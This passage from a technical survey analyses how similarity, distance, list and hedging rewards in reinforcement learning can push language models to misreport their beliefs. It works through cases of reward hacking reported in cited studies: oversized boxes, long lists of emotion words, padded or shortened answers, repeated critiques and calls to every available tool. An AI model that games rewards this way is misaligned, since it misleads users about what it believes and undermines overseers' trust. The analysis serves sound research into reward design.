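Ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. Reinforcement learning with the same similarity measure as its reward has the same optimum, but it trains the model to produce the consensus output directly. A sufficiently probable answer is still guaranteed to be the best report, but that gives little protection here. If a wrong output can earn a reward of 0.89, as in the drug example, the guarantee applies only above a probability of about 0.9, and in free text a model rarely assigns that much probability to one exact string.

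### Rewards that compare embeddings

With embeddings, the calculation takes a simple form. Scale every vector to length 1, and let v(*y*) be the vector for answer *y* and *p*(*y*) the probability the model gives to it. The cosine between the report *h* and the reference *y* is then the dot product v(*h*)·v(*y*), so the expected reward is

Σ *p*(*y*) v(*h*)·v(*y*) = v(*h*)·m, where m = Σ *p*(*y*) v(*y*).

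The vector m is the average of the vectors for the answers the model thinks possible, weighted by the probability it gives each one. The model's expected reward depends on its belief only through m, so two quite different beliefs with the same m have the same best report.

Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0 with the first. The first answer's expected reward is 0.4, while each of the others has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54. The most probable answer therefore has the lowest expected reward, as it would if the other two had any cosine similarity above 1/3.

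In practice, the embeddings of unrelated answers to the same question are rarely perpendicular, because the answers share a topic and often a sentence pattern. This narrows the gap between the expected rewards but doesn't necessarily close it. If the first answer had a cosine of 0.5 with each of the others, the expected rewards would be 0.70 and 0.74.

A text other than these three could score even higher. No output can score more than the length of m, which is 0.70 in the perpendicular case, and an output would reach that limit if its vector pointed exactly along m. Whether any sentence has such a vector depends on the embedding model. Such a sentence would be a compromise answer, like 1922 in the second year example.

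### When the consensus is the honest answer

There is a good case for similarity rewards, because the most probable string can be a poor guide to what a model believes. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a shop opens on Sundays. It assigns a probability of 0.07 to each of ten ways the reference might say so, and the remaining 0.30 to a single wording, "closed on Sundays". A reward for identical strings would therefore favour "closed on Sundays". If the ten "open" wordings have a similarity of 0.6 with one another and none with "closed on Sundays", each has an expected reward of 0.07 + 0.63 × 0.6 ≈ 0.45, against 0.30 for "closed on Sundays", so a similarity reward favours the answer the model believes.

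When every plausible output means the same thing, as when translating a clear sentence, the consensus output does not misstate the model's beliefs about the world. It is the most typical wording, which is usually what the user wants. Eikema and Aziz defend the method on the same grounds, arguing that translation, unlike many classification problems, has multiple right answers.

The difficulty starts when the plausible outputs answer the question differently. Group them by the answer they give. Suppose an output earns *a* on average from references that give the same answer and *b* from references that give any other answer, and that *a* and *b* are the same for every output. An output whose answer has probability *P* then has an expected reward of

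*aP* + *b*(1 − *P*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*P*.

As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the best report gives the most probable answer. The reward works like exact match applied to answers instead of strings, with a different scale and starting point. Rewarding similar wordings of the same answer therefore doesn't by itself give the model a reason to misreport its beliefs. That reason can arise when some wrong answers earn more than others, or some right answers earn less than others.

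The diagnosis example fails on the first count, because "food poisoning" earns 0.5 when the correct answer is "lead poisoning" and nothing when it is "appendicitis". The shop example can fail on the second count. If the similarity among the ten "open" wordings is lowered from 0.6 to 0.3, each earns only 0.26 on average, and "closed on Sundays" becomes the best report even though the model is 70% sure that the shop is open. A similarity reward can therefore favour an answer because its wording is easy to predict.

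### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, trained language models to follow general instructions with BLEU as the only reward, instead of the usual reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. They first tested how often BLEU and reward models matched human preferences, using about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU gave the preferred answer the higher score 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched users' preferences 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time.

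BLEU compared most favourably with the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on maths and reasoning. Chang and colleagues think the likely cause is that people can write the same mathematical expression in many ways, which would lead BLEU to give right answers too little credit. The drug example suggests a second possible cause, that a wrong result in an otherwise matching solution lowers the score very little. Their analysis doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

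They collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks because BLEU had done well there, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest. They trained three base models on these prompts with GRPO, for one pass with eight answers per prompt. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU, and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the reference answers. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests, judged by another language model.

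| Base model | Before training | Fine-tuning, one pass | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU scored slightly below the reward model on the larger Qwen model, further below it on the smaller one and slightly above it on Llama. Random rewards barely improved the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. Fine-tuning for as many steps as GRPO was a stronger baseline, scoring 45.8, 37.7 and 32.1 on the three models. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, a reward based on BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of words in context, led to a score of 44.2, compared with 45.3 for BLEU.

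The score depended heavily on the choice of reference. The larger Qwen model reached that 45.3 with the dataset's own references, but only 34.6, barely above its starting point, with references written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier comparison, Gemini's references had been about four and a half times as long as the answers they were used to score. Any consensus is about what the reference will look like, including its length and style.

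Two co-authors who hadn't set up the comparison also judged 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote which. One found the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did in 52.5%. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better on two sets of questions and equally well on a third. These results are evidence against the worry that training on word overlap teaches a model to imitate wording without substance.

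The study by Chang and colleagues is weaker evidence about misreporting. Its factual check counts how many of a response's claims a web search supports, and a response can do well on it without answering the question correctly. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka and gave a birth date that the check rejected, along with many general statements that it accepted. Models trained in other ways also gave rejected dates, so the error can't be attributed to BLEU. But the example shows that the fact the user asked for may take up only a few words of a long answer. Chang and colleagues measured the quality of the outputs and did not compare them with the probabilities the models gave to competing answers. Most of the training tasks also allowed many acceptable wordings, and a consensus does the least harm on tasks of that kind.

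### Similarity rewards for function calls

When a language model uses software, it writes a function call, which names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments, such as a city and a number of nights. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) rewards these calls for similarity to a reference call. They do this because a task often has several valid solutions, and an all-or-nothing reward punishes every one except the reference.

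The grader first checks the format and gives a badly formed output −1. It then scores each argument in the call. Text gets its ROUGE-L F1 score against the reference, while numbers and true-or-false values get 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The call's similarity is the sum of these scores divided by the number of different arguments in either the model's call or the reference call. If the model replies in ordinary language instead of making a call, it gets the reply's ROUGE-L F1 score.

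Ni and colleagues compared this similarity reward with a binary one on a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had already learned from a larger model. The similarity reward led to only a slightly higher score on the BFCLv3 benchmark, 51.70 against 51.05. The gap was larger on ACEBench, which requires a format unlike the training data's, at 53.0 against 35.7. The model had scored 39.0 there before reinforcement learning, so the binary reward made it worse. The finer signal evidently helped a small model that fails often.

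The incentive depends on the argument being scored. Many different strings work as a search query, so partial credit for similar text is reasonable. But for a destination, ROUGE-L gives "San Diego" half credit when the correct answer is "San Jose", because both contain "San", even though a booking for San Diego is no use to someone who wanted San Jose.

Exact matching within each argument doesn't remove the problem either, because the reward averages the arguments' scores. Suppose a user asks to repeat an earlier trip, and the model gives a probability of 0.4 to Paris for two nights, 0.3 to Rome for five nights and 0.3 to Madrid for five nights. Paris is the most probable city and five is the most probable number of nights. A call for five nights in Paris, a trip the model is certain the user never took, therefore has the highest expected similarity, (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.50. The expected similarity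 is 0.40 for the most probable trip and 0.45 for Rome or Madrid.

STAR may prevent this by dividing the total similarity by the number of distinct calls in the output and the reference combined. If two calls that only partly agree count as distinct, a nearly correct call earns half as much. Five nights in Paris then drops to 0.25 and Rome or Madrid to 0.375, so the most probable trip, still at 0.40, is again the best report.

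## Rewards for being close in number, place or image region

Numbers, places and image regions have their own measures of closeness, so a grader can score a near miss without comparing words or embeddings. It converts the error in years or kilometres, or the area of overlap, into a reward. The formula for this conversion affects which answer has the highest expected reward, so two formulas that look equally sensible can favour different answers from a model with the same beliefs.

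### Means, medians and windows

Suppose the penalty is the square of the error. Let μ be the mean of the model's belief, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the model reports *x* and the true value is *Y*, the expected penalty is

E(*x* − *Y*)² = (*x* − μ)² + E(*Y* − μ)².

The last term is the variance of the belief, which the report can't change. The other term is zero only when *x* = μ, so the best report is the mean.

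If the penalty is the plain size of the error, imagine raising the report by a tiny amount δ. The error grows by δ if the truth is at or below the report and shrinks by δ if the truth is above it. The expected penalty therefore changes by

δ × (probability at or below *x* − probability above *x*).

Moving the report toward one side increases the expected reward as long as more than half the probability lies on that side, so the best report is the median.

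Brehmer and Gneiting showed that a tolerance window favours the midpoint of the window that holds the most probability. Almost every rule gives a different result for the belief from the first year example (1912 at 0.40, 1921 at 0.35 and 1922 at 0.25).

| Reward | Best report |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1912 |
| Absolute error | 1921 |
| Squared error | 1918 (the mean is 1917.65) |
| Within two years | any year from 1920 to 1923 |
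| Within five years | 1917 |

The model is certain that the building did not open in 1917 or 1918. In the second example, 1920 and 1924 are equally likely. The expected squared error is smallest for 1922, while the expected absolute error is the same for every year from 1920 to 1924.

These differences arise from beliefs that are lopsided or have several peaks. When a belief has a single peak and is symmetric around it, the mean, the median and the most probable value coincide, and any reward that falls equally on both sides as the error grows favours that value.

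### Telling the forecaster the score

Statistical forecasting has the same problem. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knows the process behind the values and reports the true mean each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has a lower error relative to the forecast (0.87 against 0.97).

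She loses because nobody told her what counted as a good forecast. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what she knows but also learns in advance how forecasts will be scored, and gives the best report for that scoring function. He ties with her on squared error and beats all three of the others on every other measure. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster needs to know either the scoring function or which summary to report, such as the mean. If the forecaster is told the summary, the scoring function must be one for which that summary is the best report.

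Reinforcement learning puts a model in Mr. Bayes's position. The prompt may ask only for a number, but thousands of graded attempts train the model to give the summary of its beliefs that earns the most reward on average.

Scoring by absolute percentage error can even favor an answer that the model thinks is probably wrong. This measure divides the error by the true value, so it heavily penalizes overestimates of small numbers. In three of the four surveys of businesses that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. Suppose a model is 75% sure that a figure is 200 and 25% sure that it is 50. Answering 200 has an expected error of 75%, because there is a 25% chance that it is 300% too high. Answering 50 has an expected error of only 56%, so the model does better by answering 50. Gneiting recommends that businesses reconsider the measure. Forecasters who report a whole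 distribution don't have to choose one number to summarize it, and graders can still give them credit for closeness.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes one suggestive case of a language model settling on a middle value. The experimenters used GRPO to train models to predict how people choose between two options. Some runs collapsed, with the model repeating one chain of reasoning and predicting 50% for each option on every problem. A model that couldn't tell which option people would prefer could limit its error by predicting 50%. But the experiments don't isolate the cause, and a model can also get stuck on one output because its attempts have stopped varying. The experimenters tried squared error, cross-entropy and bonuses for diverse predictions to prevent the collapse. In a comparison of three rewards without GRPO's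 normalisation, one minus the absolute error gave the most stable training.

### Distance on a map

For places, the counterpart of the median is the point with the smallest average distance to the truth. If only two cities are possible, that point is the more probable city. If they are equally probable, every point on the line between them has the same average distance.

A third city changes this. Suppose three equally probable cities form a triangle with equal sides of 700 km. Naming a city gives an average error of 467 km, while the centre of the triangle is 404 km from all three. If two of the cities were equally probable, the third would need a probability of about 46% to be a better answer than any point between them. So when the reward falls linearly with distance, the model can do best by naming a place where it is sure the photograph was not taken.

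*Eyes Will Shut* (2025) trains a model to predict the next point on a GPS track. It rewards predictions for being close to the true point and adds a second reward for being near a road, which is zero beyond 40 pixels from the nearest road. The second reward discourages the model from choosing a midpoint between two likely destinations if that midpoint is in open country, but not if it lies on a road.

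Geolocation, the task of working out where someone took a photograph, has produced several such rewards. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, use a continuous curve. If *d* is the distance in kilometres over the Earth's surface, the reward is

- 1 − 0.5*d*/750 up to 750 km,
- 0.5 − 0.3(*d* − 750)/1750 from there to 2,500 km,
- 0.2 − 0.2(*d* − 2500)/17500 beyond that.

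An extra kilometre of error lowers the distance score about four times as much in the first range as in the second, and nearly sixty times as much as in the third. The grader multiplies this score by a format score, which is zero unless the output contains exactly one valid pair of coordinates, so the model must choose a single point to earn any reward.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSE*, use a stepped reward instead. The reward falls as the answer's distance from the truth passes 1, 25, 200 and 750 km, and it is zero beyond 2,500 km. *Thinking with Map* (2026) also assigns a fixed reward to each range of distances. A stepped reward is equivalent to several tolerance windows added together. Its expected value is the sum of the rewards that each threshold adds, each weighted by the probability that the answer is within that distance of the truth.

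### Two cities a thousand kilometres apart

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two cities 1,000 km apart. It can answer with the exact coordinates of one city or with the midpoint, which is 500 km from both. The table compares the curve that Wu and colleagues use with three invented rewards. The two stepped rewards use the thresholds from *REVERSE*, with step values chosen for illustration.

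| Reward | Expected reward for one city | Expected reward for the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of Wu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Steps worth 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Steps worth 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Smooth curve, 1 − (*d*/2500)² | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Whether the model should answer with a city or the midpoint depends on where the reward drops fastest, not on whether it is smooth, since one smooth and one stepped reward favor each answer. If the reward drops steeply near the truth and then flattens, the midpoint scores far below the right city and only slightly above the wrong one, so the model should commit to a city. If it drops slowly at first, the midpoint scores almost as well as the right city and avoids the large loss from choosing the wrong one. For the stepped rewards, the midpoint has the higher expected reward exactly when the 750 km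 threshold adds more reward than the three narrower thresholds together.

With two candidate cities, Wu and colleagues' curve never gives a point between them a higher expected reward than the more probable city. This is because the curve is convex (each stretch is flatter than the one before), so the expected reward along the line joining the cities is highest at one end. With three candidates, a point between them can have a higher expected reward than any of the cities. In the 700 km triangle, every distance falls within the first, straight stretch of the curve, so the expected reward is 0.73 at the centre and 0.69 at each city.

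### Credit for the right country or state

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVista*, reward administrative levels instead of kilometres. The model gets 4 for the right city, 2 for the right state or province, 1 for the right country and 0 otherwise. The state adds 1 to the country's credit and the city adds another 2, so the expected reward for naming a city is

P(its country) + P(its state) + 2P(the city).

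Under this rule, a place the model has ruled out is never the best report, because a candidate in the same state always earns more. But a less likely candidate can still earn more on average than the most likely one. Suppose a model gives Vancouver 0.4, Los Angeles 0.3 and San Francisco 0.3. Reporting Vancouver earns 1.6 on average, while reporting either Californian city earns 1.8, because Vancouver, like 1912, is isolated from the other candidates.

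Wang and colleagues also trained a version with credit for the city alone, so their ablation directly compares partial credit with exact match. City accuracy was higher with partial credit on all three kinds of image: 79.5% against 75.0% on panoramas, 72.3% against 69.0% on ordinary photographs and 44.9% against 40.7% on satellite images. The median error was 2.35 km with partial credit and 4.11 km with city-only credit. The city-only version also made fewer tool calls.

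So partial credit did better even on the measure that exact match rewards directly. If it led the model to name less probable cities, the resulting loss of accuracy was smaller than the gain from a richer training signal. The ablation can't show whether there was such a loss, because accuracy depends on both what the model believes and how it reports it. Wang and colleagues tried only one set of credits because each run was expensive.

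The results from *REVERSE* allow a rougher check. If training had taught the model to answer between candidates, accuracy within 25 km should have fallen while accuracy within 750 km rose. After supervised training on four million photographs, the model placed 42.5% of test images within 25 km and 74.8% within 750 km. After it had learned to use search tools and gone through reinforcement learning, the first figure was up to 48.3% and the second was down to 73.5%. The search tools probably explain much of this, since a model that finds the landmark online no longer has two candidates to choose between. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained partly on 200,000 images selected for being remote or visually ambiguous. The shape of a reward matters most on images like these, but their evaluation also used accuracy at fixed distances. For geolocation, then, some of the rewards create an incentive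 to give compromise answers, but these experiments did not measure whether models give them.

### Boxes around objects

Trainers usually grade an image region by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Verma used it for RefCOCO and considered it hard to game.

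If two boxes of area 1 sit side by side at the same height and overlap by half, their IoU with each other is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A larger box that covers both has an area of 1.5, so its IoU with either is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If each of the two boxes is equally likely to be right and the reward is the IoU itself, the covering box earns 0.67. Choosing one of the two earns the same on average, since (1 + 0.33)/2 is also 0.67. The tie doesn't depend on the size of the overlap, because both choices earn 1/(2 − *o*) when the shared area is *o*. If one box is even slightly more likely to be right, choosing it is better. This supports Verma's view, at least for two candidates.

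Many trainers add a threshold, which can break the tie in favor of the covering box. If any IoU above 0.5 earns full reward, the covering box in this example always earns 1, while choosing one box earns 0.5 on average. The covering box earns full reward whenever two such boxes overlap, though choosing one also always earns it once they share more than two-thirds of their area. With a threshold of 0.3, the covering box can earn full reward whichever box is correct, even if the gap between the two is wider than either box.

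*OPERA* (2026), which trains a model to find described objects in video, reports results for a lenient threshold and a stricter one. With a threshold of 0.3, the training reward settled at about 0.75, but the final outlines scored only 26.7 on a standard quality measure. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.80 and the outlines scored 53.3. The paper attributes the first result to oversized boxes. This is the clearest observation of a box reward favouring the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the boxes spanned rival candidates. A box with three times the object's area passes a threshold of 0.3 even when the model has identified the right object, so the boxes could have been oversized only because the model placed their edges imprecisely.

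*REVERSE* includes a similar comparison. Its model selects part of a photograph for an image search and earns reward in proportion to the region's IoU with a reference region, provided the IoU is at least 0.7. In the two-box example, this gives the covering box nothing and a single choice 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would give the covering box 0.67 and leave the single choice at 0.5. When Li and colleagues made that change, the share of photographs placed within 750 km fell from 69.8% to 66.0%. They attribute the drop to off-target regions that passed the looser threshold. They had also found that the model supplying their training examples often submitted the entire image, which can overlap well with the reference without picking out any clue. They had it redraw those boxes more tightly.

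Other designers penalise size directly. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines two rewards for boxes. The first can give one predicted box credit for several true ones. The second averages performance at IoU thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95, then subtracts penalties for unsupported large boxes and for duplicates. For some text-reading tasks, it also penalises boxes that cover more than 80% of the image without support from the reference. Even before any penalty, the stricter thresholds help in the two-box example, where the covering box passes only the lowest threshold and scores 0.33, compared with 0.5 for choosing one box.

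A size penalty can't remove every compromise. A normal-sized box placed halfway between the two candidates has an IoU of 0.6 with each, so it would earn full reward under a single threshold of 0.5 without incurring the size penalty.

When the model in *GroundAnything* has to point at something, the location credit is exp(−½(*d*/75)²), where *d* is the distance from the target on a grid running from 0 to 999 across the image, and it is zero beyond 200 units. This curve is flat near the truth, like the rewards that favoured the midpoint between the cities. If two equally likely buttons on a screen are 100 units apart, pointing at one earns 0.71 on average, while pointing midway between them earns 0.80. The midpoint earns more until the buttons are about 166 units apart. This result comes from the formula alone, because Yu and colleagues' experiments concern accuracy, speed and design choices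 and don't establish whether the trained model points between two likely targets.

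## Lists, hedged wording and vague answers

A model that writes free text has more ways to avoid choosing than a model that draws a box. Asked when the building opened, the model in the first year example could answer "1912 or 1921", "possibly 1912" or "in the early twentieth century", or it could describe the building and leave out the date. Any of these could honestly report what the model believes, but each could also be the answer that scores highest. Lists score well when a grader gives credit for including the right answer and deducts too little for the wrong ones. Hedged answers score well when a judge can't count a qualified claim as false. Being vague or leaving out the date scores well when a grader penalises false statements and gives no credit for informative ones.

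### When a longer list earns more

Graders often score lists by F1, as ROUGE does for words, but counting items instead. If a question has one correct answer and a list of *n* items includes it, precision (the share of listed items that are correct) is 1/*n* and recall (the share of correct items that the list includes) is 1, so

F1 = 2 × (1/*n*) × 1 / (1/*n* + 1) = 2/(*n* + 1).

A list without the correct answer scores 0. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the candidates' probabilities, highest first. The best single answer has an expected reward of *p*₁ and the best pair has ⅔(*p*₁ + *p*₂), so adding the second candidate raises the expected reward when *p*₂ is more than half of *p*₁. If the *n* candidates already listed have a total probability of *S*, adding another raises the expected reward when its probability exceeds *S*/(*n* + 1), which is half the list's current expected reward. If the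 next most probable candidate doesn't meet this condition, none of the less probable ones do either.

Some graders only check whether the output contains the correct answer. A list's expected reward is then the probability that it contains the correct answer, which never falls as the list grows.

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1912, 1921 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
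| 1912, 1921, 1922 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Under F1, a model choosing between two candidates gets a higher expected score by naming both unless it is at least two-thirds sure of one. With nine equally likely candidates, naming one scores 0.11 on average and naming all nine scores 0.20.

A list that F1 favours always includes the most probable answer, so it misrepresents the model's belief less than answering 1921 alone. But "1912 or 1921" rules out 1922, which the model gives a probability of 0.25, and doesn't show which of the two years is more likely. The formula *S*/(*n* + 1) also determines where the list stops. A user who wanted a best guess should get 1912, and a user who wanted every plausible year has a standard for "plausible" that is unrelated to the formula.

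Graders of text usually count words instead of items, which changes when a second answer is worth adding. If the reference is one year and the answer "1912 or 1921" includes it, one of the answer's three words is right and the score is 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The expected reward is half of *p*₁ + *p*₂, which can't exceed the *p*₁ expected from giving only the likelier year, so the word "or" removes the incentive to list both. With two-word names that share no words, the second name is worth adding if its probability is more than three-quarters of the first's, and for longer names the threshold falls towards a half. Separating the names with commas avoids the penalty for "or" if the grader ignores punctuation.

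### Lists in trained models

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine, and compared three rewards. The exact-match and containment rewards were 1 for success and −1 for failure, while the word-level F1 reward was the F1 score itself. The table shows results averaged over three sets of questions.

| Reward in training | Test: exact match | Test: containment | Test: F1 |
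|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 36.3 | 39.7 | 44.2 |
| Containment | 50.5 | 59.5 | 63.2 |
| F1 | 53.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 |

The exact-match model gave the shortest responses and scored lowest overall, even on the exact-match test. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match was too strict for open-ended questions. On the HotpotQA set, however, the exact-match model scored 55.0 on that test, above the containment model's 53.4 and below the F1 model's 58.0.

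Training on F1 produced the longest responses, but their length includes the reasoning and searches, so it doesn't show whether the final answers were lists. After training on containment, the model often wrote long responses that surrounded the right answer with irrelevant information. The table gives a rough check on this, because an answer that contains the reference without matching it must have extra words. Of the answers that contained the reference, about 15% had extra words after training on containment, 13% after F1 and 9% after exact match. Containment therefore led to slightly more padding than F1, but far less than the wholesale listing it would reward. The extra words may also be a middle name or an explanation rather than another candidate answer.

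*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports a stronger effect in a similar search model. When trained with a reward the paper calls exact match, the model tended to write excessively long answers to raise the chance of including the correct one, and its developers switched to F1. A strict exact match would give such answers no reward, so the grader presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference answer.

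Precision matters just as much when the listed items are actions. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trains a model to call software tools for chemistry questions. When rewarded for recall alone, the model learned to call every tool. Adding precision to the reward raised the F1 of its tool choices from 32.82 to 95.38 and brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the correct number. The listing rule did little harm here, probably because the trained model could tell which tools it needed.

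Models can exploit F1 too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques that resembled human ones. When the reward was based on recall, it wrote too many critiques. An F1-based reward worked better at first, but late in a long run the model began repeating identical critiques, so the experimenters told the judge to look for repetition. *LongTraceRL* (2026) found that when wrong answers could earn rubric points, the model drifted towards listing names from the documents that resembled the expected ones. Its average test score was 57.1, compared with 59.0 when only correct answers earned those points.

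The clearest example of a model learning to list comes from emotion recognition. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to watch a video and name a person's emotions in any words. The grader reduces each word to its base form, replaces it with a standard synonym, and maps it to a broader category on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups related feelings. It then deletes duplicates, computes F1 and averages the result over five such wheels.

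The model learned to output long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while each extra word may match the reference. Adding an emotion from a different category reduces precision, but it can still raise the expected score, as the listing rule shows.

To discourage this, they multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever the answer had more emotion words than the reference. For *a* words in the answer and *r* in the reference, they tried three versions:

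- 1/(*a* − *r* + 1),
- *r*/*a*,
- log *r* / log *a*.

For a six-word answer and a two-word reference, the three length penalties tested in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) multiply the reward by 0.20, 0.33 and 0.39. All three stopped the overlong answers. The test scores were 67.44, 67.79 and 68.05, compared with 68.39 without a penalty and 62.52 before reinforcement learning, so the long lists accounted for at most about one point of a six-point gain. The first penalty also caused what the paper calls reward degradation. Over three runs each, the second and third averaged 68.05 and 68.00, which is effectively a tie.

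If a question has one correct answer, these penalties remove the incentive to list. The first two both equal 1/*a*, so a two-item list earns a third of *p*₁ + *p*₂, which is always less than *p*₁. The third penalty, meant to be the mildest, becomes the harshest because log 1 is zero, so any list earns nothing.

A person in a video can feel several things at once, though, so "nervous, dissatisfied" may be a complete and honest answer. Neither study compares the extra words with the probabilities the model gave them. The habit may have spread to tasks where it was unhelpful. Scores fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on four tests of whether a person's sentiment is positive or negative, which Lian and colleagues attribute partly to the model naming nuanced emotions where a simple label would do.

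### When saying less earns more

In the first year example, the model gives "the 1920s" a probability of 0.60 and "the twentieth century" a probability of 1. If a grader checks only whether an answer is true, the vaguer answer has the higher expected reward. Both answers are honest, but neither gives the specific year the user asked for.

A model can also have an incentive to drop content from long answers. Suppose an answer earns 1 if every sentence in it is supported and 0 otherwise. If each of *n* sentences independently has probability *q* of being supported, the expected reward is *q*^*n*. With *q* at 0.95, an answer of sixteen sentences earns 0.44 on average and one of eight earns 0.66. Adding a sentence lowers the expected reward even when the model is 99% certain of it, so the model does best to write as little as the grader allows.

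In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with this kind of reward. They also measured how well each answer covered a checklist of key points for its question.

| Model | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
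| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |

The formula roughly estimates how much of the improvement came from saying less. If the DeepSeek model's sentences had stayed as reliable as before, cutting them from 19.4 to 8.6 would have raised the share of fully supported answers to about 50%, close to the 51.2% observed. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 32%, which accounts for just over half of the improvement. These estimates are crude because they apply a single rate to averages over four different tests, but they suggest that the DeepSeek model learned mostly to say less.

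In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank so sharply within a few steps that Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. This discourages answers of only a few words, but above the minimum length each extra sentence still adds risk without adding reward. Giving separate credit for covering the key points addresses the cause. With a reward that combined support, coverage and general quality, Qwen wrote 24.9 factual sentences per answer and 27.3% of its answers were fully supported, both improvements on the original model.

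An omission isn't a false statement, and a model that knows nothing about a point should leave it out or say it doesn't know. But under the all-or-nothing reward, the model's reason to omit a guess also applies, though less strongly, to a fact it is 99% sure of. Readers therefore can't tell from an omission whether the model knew the fact.

### Errors, omissions and hedges in captions

Image captions allow all these options. Suppose a photograph shows a shop awning that is probably red but might be orange. The caption can describe the awning as "red" or as "red or orange", or not mention its colour.

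*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares rewards for this task. The experimenters first trained Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that reads images, to imitate detailed captions written by Gemini 3 Pro. They then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, with eight captions per image and Gemini as the judge. They tested the results on 160 images that had captions written by people. Gemini compared each new caption with the human one and the image, and counted false claims (hallucinations) and missing facts.

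In two versions, one with a reference caption for comparison and one without, the judge gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Both versions quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became shorter and left out more facts, especially without the reference. On a separate benchmark, the score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 before reinforcement learning to 37.0 with the reference and 31.1 without it. The judge's instructions may have contributed, since they told it to penalise hallucination more than omission.

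The alternative reward has the judge list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, check each against the image, and grade any error by severity. A false claim has a weight of 1.6, a missing detail 1.25 and a minor style fault 1. The main version compares the model's total with the reference caption's. This version raised the score for the number of objects to 49.8.

These weights set the price of a guess. If the reference mentions the awning's colour, leaving it out costs 1.25. Stating the most probable colour costs 1.6 if it is wrong, so stating it is better when its probability exceeds 1 − 1.25/1.6, or about 22%. With equal weights, stating a colour is never worse than omitting it, however unsure the model is. The results follow this pattern:

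| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

"Red or orange" would avoid both drawbacks if the judge accepted it. A model that is 95% sure the awning is red would then hedge as readily as one that is 55% sure, because hedging would carry no penalty and answering "red" would risk an error. Readers can learn how sure the model is from an honest hedge, but not from one it uses whenever it is less than certain.

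*ClaimDiff-RL* guards against this in two ways. The judge's instructions treat "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and allow it when the image is ambiguous. A separate program counts hedging phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "about", "hard to tell" and "red or orange", and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 × max(0, *h* − *f*)),

where *h* is the number of hedges and *f* is a free quota of one for every full 90 words. One hedge above the quota lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%.

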